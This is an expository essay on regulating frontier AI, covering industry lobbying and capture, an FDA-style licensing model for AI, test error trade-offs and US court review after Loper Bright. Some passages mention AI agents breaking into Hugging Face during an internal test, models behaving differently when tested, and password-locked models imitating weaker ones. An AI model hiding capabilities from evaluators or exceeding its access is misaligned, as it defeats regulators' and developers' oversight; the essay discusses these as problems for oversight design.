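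The counts show which channels informed people considered important, and the examples show how each one works, but neither establishes how often companies use a channel or whether it changed a law. The sample was not random and left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and most of them feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors, which was the main fear in 2023.

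Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Among the most common were companies' evasion of existing laws and claims that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture takes place. Their definition is also very wide. It includes breaking copyright law, which does not in itself capture a regulator, and claims that a rule will slow innovation, which are sometimes true. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of their success.

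### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying is the easiest channel to measure, because federal law requires companies to report their spending. Anthropic reported at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, a total of $5.79 million according to Infobae. The three figures are not fully comparable, because Nvidia used a different accounting method.

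The sums that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The subjects of the lobbying are more relevant to the charge of capture, because OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and on frameworks for safety oversight, which an AI agency would handle. But the filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed each provision, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense does not prove that a company got what it wanted.

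By November 2025 an election fund called Leading the Future had raised over $100 million, about 17 times what those three companies spent on lobbying in their record quarter. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the fund as generally opposed to AI regulation. It began a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose bill would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. An affiliate spent $10 million on advertisements for a single federal rule that would override state laws. Meta started two more funds, one of which pledged "tens of millions".

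Money like this reaches the legislators who would write an agency's statute, years before the agency has any officials to influence. The spending also fits the interviewees' fears better than the essayists' predictions, since Leading the Future was trying to stop rules that its donors' companies might have to follow. But the industry is not united on this, as Anthropic's draft safety bill shows.

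### Who has the information

Legislators who know they lack expertise turn to experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that most AI experts work for the dominant companies. An agency would have the same problem, and some scholars expect well-resourced companies to exploit it by overwhelming regulators with technical material.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea on 2,664 public comments sent to federal agencies about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through comments alone.

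That result is useful, but citations are a poor measure of the information that matters most. When a developer tells an agency how its unreleased model behaves, it has nothing to cite, and nobody outside the company can contradict it. The study also doesn't cover private meetings. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

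The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly a regulator can fail when it relies on the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check all of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. For the MAX, these were Boeing employees, and 39% of them reported feeling undue pressure in a 2016 company survey described by the House transport committee's investigation. During development, Boeing gave more power to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change in time, and the American pilots' manuals did not mention the system.

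The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

Deceiving a regulator is fraud rather than capture, but the FAA had delegated so much of the checking to Boeing that the deception was easier to carry out and harder to notice. Congress widened this delegation in a law that Boeing had lobbied for. The law passed about three weeks before the first crash, too late to have affected the MAX's approval. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules, requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. An AI agency that accepted developers' own test results would be in the FAA's position, without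 aviation's long record of accidents to learn from.

### Staff and outlook

An agency could reduce this dependence by hiring people from the industry, but an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues disagreed about how much this already mattered. One expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after". Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry.

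People have since moved between government and industry in both directions. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, formerly of the data company Scale AI, became the president's science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic. In France, Cédric O, a former digital minister, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei's interviewees said O had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral. Only the French case involves an alleged attempt to change a particular rule. The American moves show how small the pool of experts is, but a change of job is not evidence that anyone improperly influenced a decision.

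Officials may also adopt the industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. They attend the same events and admire the same people. Some interviewees described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date.

From 1954 the law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety, which encouraged a sympathetic outlook toward the industry. Critics came to think that the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety, particularly after long public hearings in 1972 and 1973 exposed doubts among its own researchers about emergency cooling systems. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

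When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, much of its regulatory staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. The split had removed a conflict of duties but did not quickly change how people thought. Companies were not the only source of that attitude, since the old commission's officials had promoted nuclear power partly because Congress told them to. A legislature that wants an AI agency to be strict should therefore not also ask it to help the country's AI companies compete.

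### Entry costs

In the classic theory of capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Thierer, Chilson, Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan all relied on some version of this theory. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork over far more customers than a start-up can.

It is less clear that licensing would keep out competitors at the frontier. One of Wei's interviewees, an economist, said that building regulatory barriers makes no sense when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most companies out. Altman's proposal would also have put lighter requirements on smaller developers. Congress could even reverse the effect by placing the burden of a licence only on large companies. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, as Guha and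 colleagues describe it, would require a licence only from "dominant" platforms, identified by their users and sales.

The theory applies better to companies just below the threshold, which would have to pay the full cost of compliance as soon as they tried to catch up. University laboratories would have a similar problem if the threshold fell, or if Congress never raised it as computing got cheaper.

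### Replies to the charge

Carpenter and Moss, whose book questioned the use of Olney's letter, call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. By this distinction, critics who show that AI companies would influence an agency have not yet shown that it would be worse than no agency. In both of the older cases, Congress decided that the regulator was failing but kept the licensing requirement. But the distinction does not help defend an agency whose only real effect is to protect its biggest licensees.

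Good design can weaken several of the channels of capture. Congress could restrict the jobs officials take after leaving the agency, though Wei and colleagues warn that such limits can also keep out people the agency needs. It could pay for the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, which have been an issue at the FDA for decades. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends incident reports and independent audits under government oversight, so that officials can check companies' claims without a much larger staff. To keep entry costs down, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes duties that grow with a model's capability, free compliance software and grants for academic model builders.

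Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough to curb industry influence, and many thought little could be done directly about regulators sharing the industry's outlook. An agency could not shut the companies out either. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argued in April 2026 that excluding the people who build AI would produce "ignorant policy". That argument is a good reason to ask developers how a test might go wrong, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the pass mark.

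Safeguards against capture by AI companies would also leave the regulator exposed to other interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who could press the regulator to hold AI back. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats the regulator itself as a possible threat, since a government's aims may not include safety.

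The remaining reply to the capture charge is that companies will go on judging themselves if nobody else does. The September 2026 accord does little to change that because it is voluntary. Wei and colleagues count an absence of regulation as a possible result of capture, so the industry may have got what it wanted even if there is no agency.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns, and the rules for releasing new models became a main subject of lobbying. Companies can lobby officials about such decisions in private meetings. A licensing agency would attract the same lobbyists, but it would normally have to give reasons for refusing a licence and defend them in court.

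## The drug-approval model applied to AI, 2023–2026

Many people who call for AI licensing have the FDA's approval of new medicines in mind. Tutt made the comparison in 2017, and after Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 several researchers worked out what copying the agency would involve, though they drew on different models. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, draws on 20 expert interviews and examines the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* concentrates on medicines. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) has the most detailed procedure, taken mostly from the approval of new aircraft designs. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on preventing capture, and Carson Ezell, examines the idea's pitfalls.

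### How a medicine reaches the market

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to any person, the company must send the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

Phase 1 trials give the drug to about 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients. Before phase 3, the company and the agency normally agree on the endpoint, which is the outcome the trial will measure, such as survival after five years. One phase can take from a few months to four years, and the whole series can take a decade.

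The company then applies for approval and hands over all its results. A team of doctors, statisticians and chemists reanalyses the data and inspects factories and trial sites. It normally has six or ten months to decide, depending on how urgent the drug is. In difficult cases the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote. The vote does not bind the agency, which either approves the drug or tells the company what is missing.

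Since 1962, U.S. law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. The FDA has usually taken this to mean two trials, each with a result that would occur less than one time in 20 if the drug did nothing. Approval covers a stated use and dose. After approval, the company must report harmful reactions, and the agency can require more studies, add warnings or withdraw approval.

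The 1962 law also required companies to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling once 60 days had passed without an objection. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data before the time ran out. Anyone drafting an AI law faces a choice between the same two rules. The choice matters most if the new agency is short of staff, because under the older rule, companies could release any system the agency did not review in time.

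### Why control of sale matters so much

In *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, the AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's power to its control of market entry, which it calls a "big stick". A fine from an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission can amount to "little more than a budget line" for a big technology company. A drug company that has spent ten years on a medicine earns nothing from it until the FDA approves it, so the company runs tests it would otherwise skip and shows the agency the results.

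Carpenter and Ezell, in a passage Salvador quotes, point out that the newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company needs the agency's goodwill to get its next drug approved. Salvador expects AI developers to feel the same pressure, because rivals overtake each frontier model within about a year. He suggests that Boeing was more willing to evade the rules on the 737 MAX because aircraft makers depend less on constant approvals of new designs.

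The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, a memo on a meeting of specialists in medicine, law and computing, reports that the FDA's power falls sharply after a product goes on sale. It also values the FDA as a source of knowledge, because companies had to study how their drugs worked in order to sell them, and doctors and researchers learned from the results. Doctors and insurers can refuse a drug that the FDA should not have approved. AI has few such intermediaries, since anyone can use a chatbot directly.

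A ban on sale would probably hurt an AI developer less than a drug company. A medicine that nobody may buy is worthless, but a developer can still use an unreleased model to write its own software or help design the next model. A ban would still be a serious threat to a company that needs customer revenue to pay for its data centres.

### The same steps for a frontier model

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A developer would need its permission to train any model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The application would describe the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. The developer would also predict how capable the model would be at several checkpoints during training.

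If the model turned out more capable than predicted, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The agency could halt training, for example if the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training. Meanwhile, the developer and the agency would agree on requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. The developer would run the experiments, and the agency would repeat a sample of them, without saying in advance which, and add its own private tests. A board of officials and outside experts would then decide whether to allow release, and any permit would state how the developer could deploy the model.

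| Step for a drug | Counterpart for a frontier model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test on people | Permission to train, or to use the model inside the company | Training may produce abilities nobody predicted |
| Phased trials | Tests during training, then release to small groups of users | A small group may not include the one user who would do serious harm |
| Application | Test results, training details and security arrangements | The developer cannot fully explain its own model |
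| Review | The agency repeats some tests and adds its own | A model may behave differently when tested |
| Advisory committee | A panel of outside scientists and members of the public | Many of the experts work for developers |
| Decision | A permit for stated kinds of deployment | Other companies build products on the model that the agency has never seen |
| Surveillance after sale | Incident reports, repeat tests and recalls | Nobody can recall a file that others have copied |

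Some versions of this plan give the public a role. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that patient representatives have a say in the FDA's approvals and suggests citizens' panels or juries for AI, along with an ombudsman to take complaints. Its proposals would also put the burden of proof on developers, as drug law does, so an agency could refuse a model it was unsure about without proving it dangerous.

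### Where a model is not like a drug

A company testing a heart drug agrees with the FDA on what would count as success, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a general-purpose model. Salvador considers this perhaps the most threatening problem for approval, since he sees no reliable way yet to write a complete list of requirements. Aviation rules include a requirement that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated, which exists because somebody foresaw that failure. Carpenter and Ezell warned that regulators may assume future harms will be no worse than past ones. They also described an "inapposite mapping" between AI and an approval system built on large samples and well-defined risks.

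The benefits are just as hard to specify. Doctors accept cancer drugs that make patients very ill because the drugs treat cancer. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so regulators have no single benefit to weigh against its risks. In its memo, the AI Now Institute urges regulators to demand evidence of benefit anyway, which is sensible for a tool sold to diagnose disease or screen job applicants. For a frontier model, an agency would probably end up judging safety alone, and would then have no good way to decide that a somewhat risky model was worth having.

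Approval before sale also comes too late for harm that starts inside the company. Unlike a drug stored in a laboratory, an AI model can do damage before it is sold, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Salvador's permit to train would involve officials earlier, and he would also require permission for internal use. He still rates covert internal use as a "deep" problem, meaning one that needs much more work, because a developer could copy a model after a supervised training run and give it to its engineers. His best safeguard is protection for whistleblowers. In 2015 a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the software the company used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

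Recalls also transfer poorly to AI. In the 1937 poisoning case that Tutt cited, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the medicine. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, amount to a single computer file. Once a developer publishes them, or a thief takes them, no inspector can collect the copies. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes compelling hosting sites to withdraw a harmful model, which would slow its spread but not remove copies already downloaded. An agency should therefore demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the model through a website it can shut down. Salvador proposes matching the tests to the kind of release, so officials would check whether users could train away an open model's safeguards.

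A tablet sold next year should be the same as the one in the trial, but developers keep retraining their models and users keep finding better ways to use them. Salvador would have developers notify the agency of changes made to fix safety problems. For significant changes, they would also rerun a sample of the tests while the model stayed on sale. The agency would also have to check that the public was using the model it had approved, because researchers have shown that a developer could make a model imitate a weaker one until somebody enters a password. Even in medicine, where the FDA already regulates AI products, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* calls for special methods for evaluating language models and for repeated checks where hospitals use them.

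The remaining difficulty is defining what the agency would approve. The FDA approves a particular substance for a particular use. The AI Now Institute asks whether the market would include any company that builds an AI system for its own use, which would make Walmart an AI company. A computing threshold gives a clear answer, but only temporarily. Salvador cites a projection that a model as capable as one at his threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost only $1 million to train by 2028. The agency would have to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but lower it to keep covering dangerous models.

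The AI Now memo suggests that FDA-style approval works best for finished applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval of the base model, plus a second approval for high-risk uses. Which approach is better depends on the harm. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can wait for a regulator to check it, but somebody trying to make a pathogen will not apply for approval of that use. Approval would therefore have to cover the base model to address deliberate mass harm. The drug model fits best where existing agencies already have some authority, and worst for the risks that prompted calls for a frontier regulator.

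### Two kinds of mistake

Any approval test can pass dangerous models and block safe ones. If developers submitted 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, and the agency's test caught 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly blocked 10% of the safe ones, the agency would approve 10 dangerous models and block 95 safe ones.

| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
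| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The test cuts the share of released models that are dangerous from one in 20 to about one in 87. But 95 of the 135 models it stops are safe, so a developer who says its failed model is safe has a 70% chance of being right. This happens because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

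Now suppose the agency tightens the pass mark, so that the test catches 96% of the dangerous models but holds up 30% of the safe ones. Two dangerous models get through, and the agency holds up 285 safe ones. It catches eight more dangerous models than before but holds up 190 more safe ones, about 24 for each extra dangerous model caught. The stricter pass mark is worth adopting only if releasing one dangerous model does more harm than holding up 24 safe ones.

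Statisticians can estimate the 24, but whether it is a worthwhile trade-off depends on risk tolerance, and the people who gain from early release may not be the ones who would suffer. Congress should therefore decide roughly how much caution it wants, let the agency set a pass mark that achieves it, and require the agency to publish its estimated error rates. Drug law does not go that far, since Congress required "substantial evidence" and the FDA worked out how much that was.

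Better tests could reduce both kinds of mistake at once, but they take time and money. An AI agency would also have trouble measuring its own errors. If developers submitted ten frontier models a year and 5% were dangerous, a test that caught 80% of the dangerous ones would let through about one a decade. If the test were much worse than the agency believed, the agency might not find out until a disaster happened.

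### Who can overrule the FDA

The FDA is not an independent agency under American law. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. In 2011 its scientists and commissioner agreed to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled them. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated. The secretary had legal authority over the agency, but she had to use it for reasons a court would accept.

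In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accuses the FDA of ordering extra reviews of drugs for political reasons, and expects an AI equivalent to punish companies the government dislikes. He prefers an approval process set by Congress to the informal vetting of frontier models that the White House began in 2026, though he would rather have neither. An agency working under a statute must tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and give companies a chance to appeal.

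Drug companies have influence through the FDA's budget. Since 1992 they have paid user fees, and in return the agency has promised to meet review deadlines. The agency and the industry negotiate the terms every five years, and Congress then has to renew them. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. By Salvador's figures, fees supply $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion for medical product safety in the 2024 budget, or about 52%. The two figures may not cover the same work, but by either one the agency depends heavily on the fees. AI Now objects that the agency has to account to the companies for how it spends the fees, and meets them far more often than it meets the public.

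A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not buy a favourable decision. The fees were one reason reviews became faster. The median review took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of their data.

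Fees would be riskier for an AI agency because it might have only a handful of companies to charge, and any one of them could threaten a large part of its budget. The Ada Lovelace Institute supports mandatory fees, partly because it wants the regulator to have resources comparable to those of medicine or aviation regulators. Britain's aviation regulator has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. A levy that Congress fixed in law would raise the money without letting companies regularly negotiate over how the agency worked.

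### Aduhelm

The FDA's outside advisers can embarrass the agency but cannot stop it from approving a drug, as its approval of Aduhelm showed. Biogen, which made the Alzheimer's treatment, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more data, it announced that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, though not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no, and the other was uncertain.

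The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using a faster route for serious diseases. This route accepts a change in a biological marker if that change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and Aduhelm removed it. The agency had not asked the committee to consider this route, and three committee members resigned.

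Other institutions then limited the damage. In 2022 Medicare, the government's insurance for older people, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. That December two House committees reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities", including close contacts with Biogen that officials had not properly recorded. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. A related medicine, Leqembi, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. This lends some support to the agency's reasoning about amyloid, but not to its reading of Biogen's results.

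An AI agency would have no equivalent of Medicare to refuse payment for a badly chosen model. It would also base more of its decisions on indirect markers than the FDA does, because a test of whether a model can describe a dangerous procedure is only an indirect sign of whether someone could carry it out. Congress could require the agency to show its advisers the evidence it relies on and to publish a reply whenever it rejects their vote. The same rules at the FDA would have exposed its change of approval route for Aduhelm before the drug was approved instead of after.

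Aduhelm was also unusual because the FDA was more lenient than its advisory committee. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that between 2008 and 2015 the FDA departed from its committees' advice about a fifth of the time, and was stricter than the committee in roughly three-quarters of those cases. Binding committee votes would therefore have made the agency more lenient overall.

### Is the FDA too cautious?

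Critics have long argued that the FDA delays or rejects good medicines. Ross Marchand, who runs the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, applied this criticism to AI in the Washington Examiner (*Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, 2026). He reported that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, while the number of drugs in testing had grown from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. He also cited rejected or delayed treatments, including a gene therapy for Huntington's disease that was said to slow the illness by 75%.

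The approval counts are weak evidence because more drugs in testing need not mean more good drugs, and the comparison depends on the year chosen. The FDA approved only 22 new drugs in 2016, so a defender could start there and claim that approvals had doubled. The 75% Huntington's result is less certain because it came from comparing patients with records of untreated people, not with a randomized control group. Marchand's complaint that the FDA went back on its own earlier guidance is more serious, if true, because a company can't plan a trial when the agency changes what it will accept.

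There is also evidence that the FDA is too lenient. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA's reviews are also relatively quick. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that its median review over the previous decade was faster than those of the European and Canadian regulators. That comparison leaves out the years of trials before an application, where most of the delay occurs.

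The best argument that a regulator will be too cautious concerns incentives. Marchand quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson, who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests to give himself "cover should anything go wrong". Reporters can find the people killed by a bad drug and the officials who approved it, but patients who die because a good drug arrives late often never know that it existed.

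An AI regulator might face the opposite pressure. Its applicants would be a few very rich companies whose customers were expecting the next model, so any delay would bring loud complaints. The people a refusal protected would not know they had been in danger.

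## What the courts allow an AI agency to decide after Loper Bright, 2024–2026

A developer that found an AI agency too slow or too strict could sue. A judge might consider whether the agency had read its statute correctly, whether Congress had clearly authorised so large a step, whether the Constitution let Congress give the agency that decision at all, and whether the agency had reasoned properly about the evidence. Judges are much stricter about some of these questions than others, so the two sides would often argue about which kind of question the case raised.

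### Chevron and its end

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, which required a permit for building or altering such a source of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole plant as one source, so a company could avoid the permit by offsetting higher emissions from one machine with cuts from another. An environmental group argued that each machine was a source. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the point and accepted the EPA's reading.

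Lower courts turned this reasoning into a two-step test. A judge first checked whether Congress had answered the question in the statute, and if it had, that answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, she had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it, even if she would have read it differently. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, two law professors, reported in 2017 that agencies had won about 77% of the time when appeals courts applied *Chevron* and about 39% when judges read the statute afresh. The gap probably exaggerates the test's effect, since judges had some freedom to decide whether to apply it after seeing how strong the agency's case was.

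*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a federal statute that let the fisheries service require boats to carry observers but did not specify whether herring crews had to pay for them. The service decided that they did, at up to about $710 a day, and two appeals courts upheld the rule. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts for six justices, and sent both cases back for the lower courts to decide again.

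Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. It tells judges to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section tells them to defer to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, and Roberts inferred that Congress would have asked for deference on law too if it had wanted it. He also rejected the assumption that Congress means to give an agency a choice whenever it writes an ambiguous phrase, since the drafters may have failed to foresee the problem. In his view, every statute has one best reading, which does not change after Congress passes it.

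For an AI regulator, the idea that a statute's meaning is fixed may matter as much as the loss of deference. Under *Chevron* an agency could revise its reading as circumstances changed, and under a 2005 ruling it could replace an earlier court's reading of an ambiguous phrase with its own. Now, once the Supreme Court has decided what "frontier model" means in a statute, the agency must apply that meaning until Congress amends the statute, however much the models change.

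### What Congress can still hand over

Judges may still give weight to an agency's opinion, depending on how thorough and well reasoned it is and how consistently the agency has held it. This approach comes from *Skidmore*, a 1944 case. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes the agency's view under it as "persuasive, not controlling". An AI agency will find it hard to be consistent. If it says in 2027 that a model becomes "new" when a developer starts a fresh training run, and finds by 2029 that developers are getting the same gains by retraining old models, it will have to choose between revising its definition and keeping its credibility with judges.

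An AI agency would have far more latitude where Congress has actually granted it discretion. Roberts accepted that Congress may tell an agency to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or act within a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In one of his examples, nuclear power companies must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the law leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase. Congress could use nearly the same wording to require developers to report any dangerous capability "as defined by" the AI agency. A judge would then check that the agency had stayed within the grant and explained its reasoning, but would not substitute her own definition.

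It is harder to predict how courts would treat the "unreasonable risk" standard in the imaginary testing law. Roberts's list of flexible words suggests that Congress would have left the ten-point line to the agency. But a judge might decide that the phrase already has a legal meaning, such as harm that outweighs a product's benefits, and hold the agency to that. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the leading opinion read "reasonably necessary" as requiring proof of a significant risk.

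Lawyers who write about AI have mostly responded with advice on drafting statutes. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock 2024), written a few weeks before the ruling, suggests a law that gives the Commerce Department discretion to define "frontier model". Conservative and liberal judges agree that Congress can do this. The AI Now Institute would go further and have the statute empower the agency to interpret any ambiguity in it and to resolve any "major questions". The institute admits that the courts might think this delegates too much power. Such a clause also looks like an attempt to restore *Chevron* for one agency, which invites a legal challenge that a grant of discretion over one or two named terms would avoid.

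Congress could also order judges to accept the agency's reasonable readings. Bullock thought this was probably lawful, and the reasoning in *Loper Bright* supports him, since the majority relied on a statute that Congress can amend. But Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that such deference is unconstitutional whatever a statute provides. If four more justices agreed with him, the order would have no effect.

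### A threshold the agency wants to lower

Suppose that in 2027 Congress passes a law covering every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and provides that the agency "may raise" this figure. The drafters worry that ordinary models will soon pass the threshold and burden small companies with paperwork. Two years later, a company with better methods trains a model using only 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In a volunteer trial, 20% of amateurs with the model complete the dangerous task, against 6% of those without it. This 14-point gap exceeds the agency's limit of ten, but the law does not cover the model. After notice and comment, the agency lowers the threshold to 10^25, and the company sues.

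The agency would almost certainly lose, because Congress authorized it to move the figure in only one direction and it moved the figure in the other. Its scientists may be right about the danger, but the judge would never reach their evidence, because showing that the agency needs a power does not show that Congress granted it. The agency might cite a general clause letting it make rules "necessary to carry out" the law, but judges usually hold that a specific limit prevails over a general grant. *Chevron* would not have helped either, since a judge applying it would have found the statute clear at the first step.

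*Loper Bright* makes a difference when the statute's wording is less clear. Suppose the law allows the agency to "adjust the figure to reflect technical progress". The agency wants to lower the figure because, it says, better methods have made 2 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as 10^26 used to be. The company replies that progress means bigger models, so Congress must have expected the figure to rise. The agency has the better argument, because "adjust" normally covers changes in both directions. Under *Chevron* its reading would only have had to be reasonable, but now it has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best.

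Leaving "training" undefined could cause more trouble. Developers first train a large model on text, then train it further by rewarding good answers. If a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations in the first stage and 0.4 × 10^26 in the second, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the law covers the model only if "training" includes both stages. Engineers could disagree about whether it does. Before 2024, courts would have accepted the agency's answer if it was reasonable. Now the agency can explain the engineering, but a judge decides what the word means.

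Bullock describes a case that shows how much *Chevron* deference could matter. The Energy Department had power to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything from one to three horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Without *Chevron*, the manufacturers would have had a better chance, because the department would have needed to show that a three-horsepower motor is small.

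As Bullock points out, the case law before 2024 called for particularly great deference on highly technical questions in fast-changing fields, like those an AI agency would raise. He expected the loss of that deference to make agencies more timid about adopting contestable readings of their statutes, even before anyone sued.

### When Congress must speak clearly

Under the major questions doctrine, judges want clear evidence that Congress meant to authorise very large agency actions. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base power-plant limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sun. Six justices held that Congress would not have authorised a decision of that size, about how the whole country makes its electricity,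 in such a vague phrase. They also weighed against the EPA that it had rarely used the provision and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

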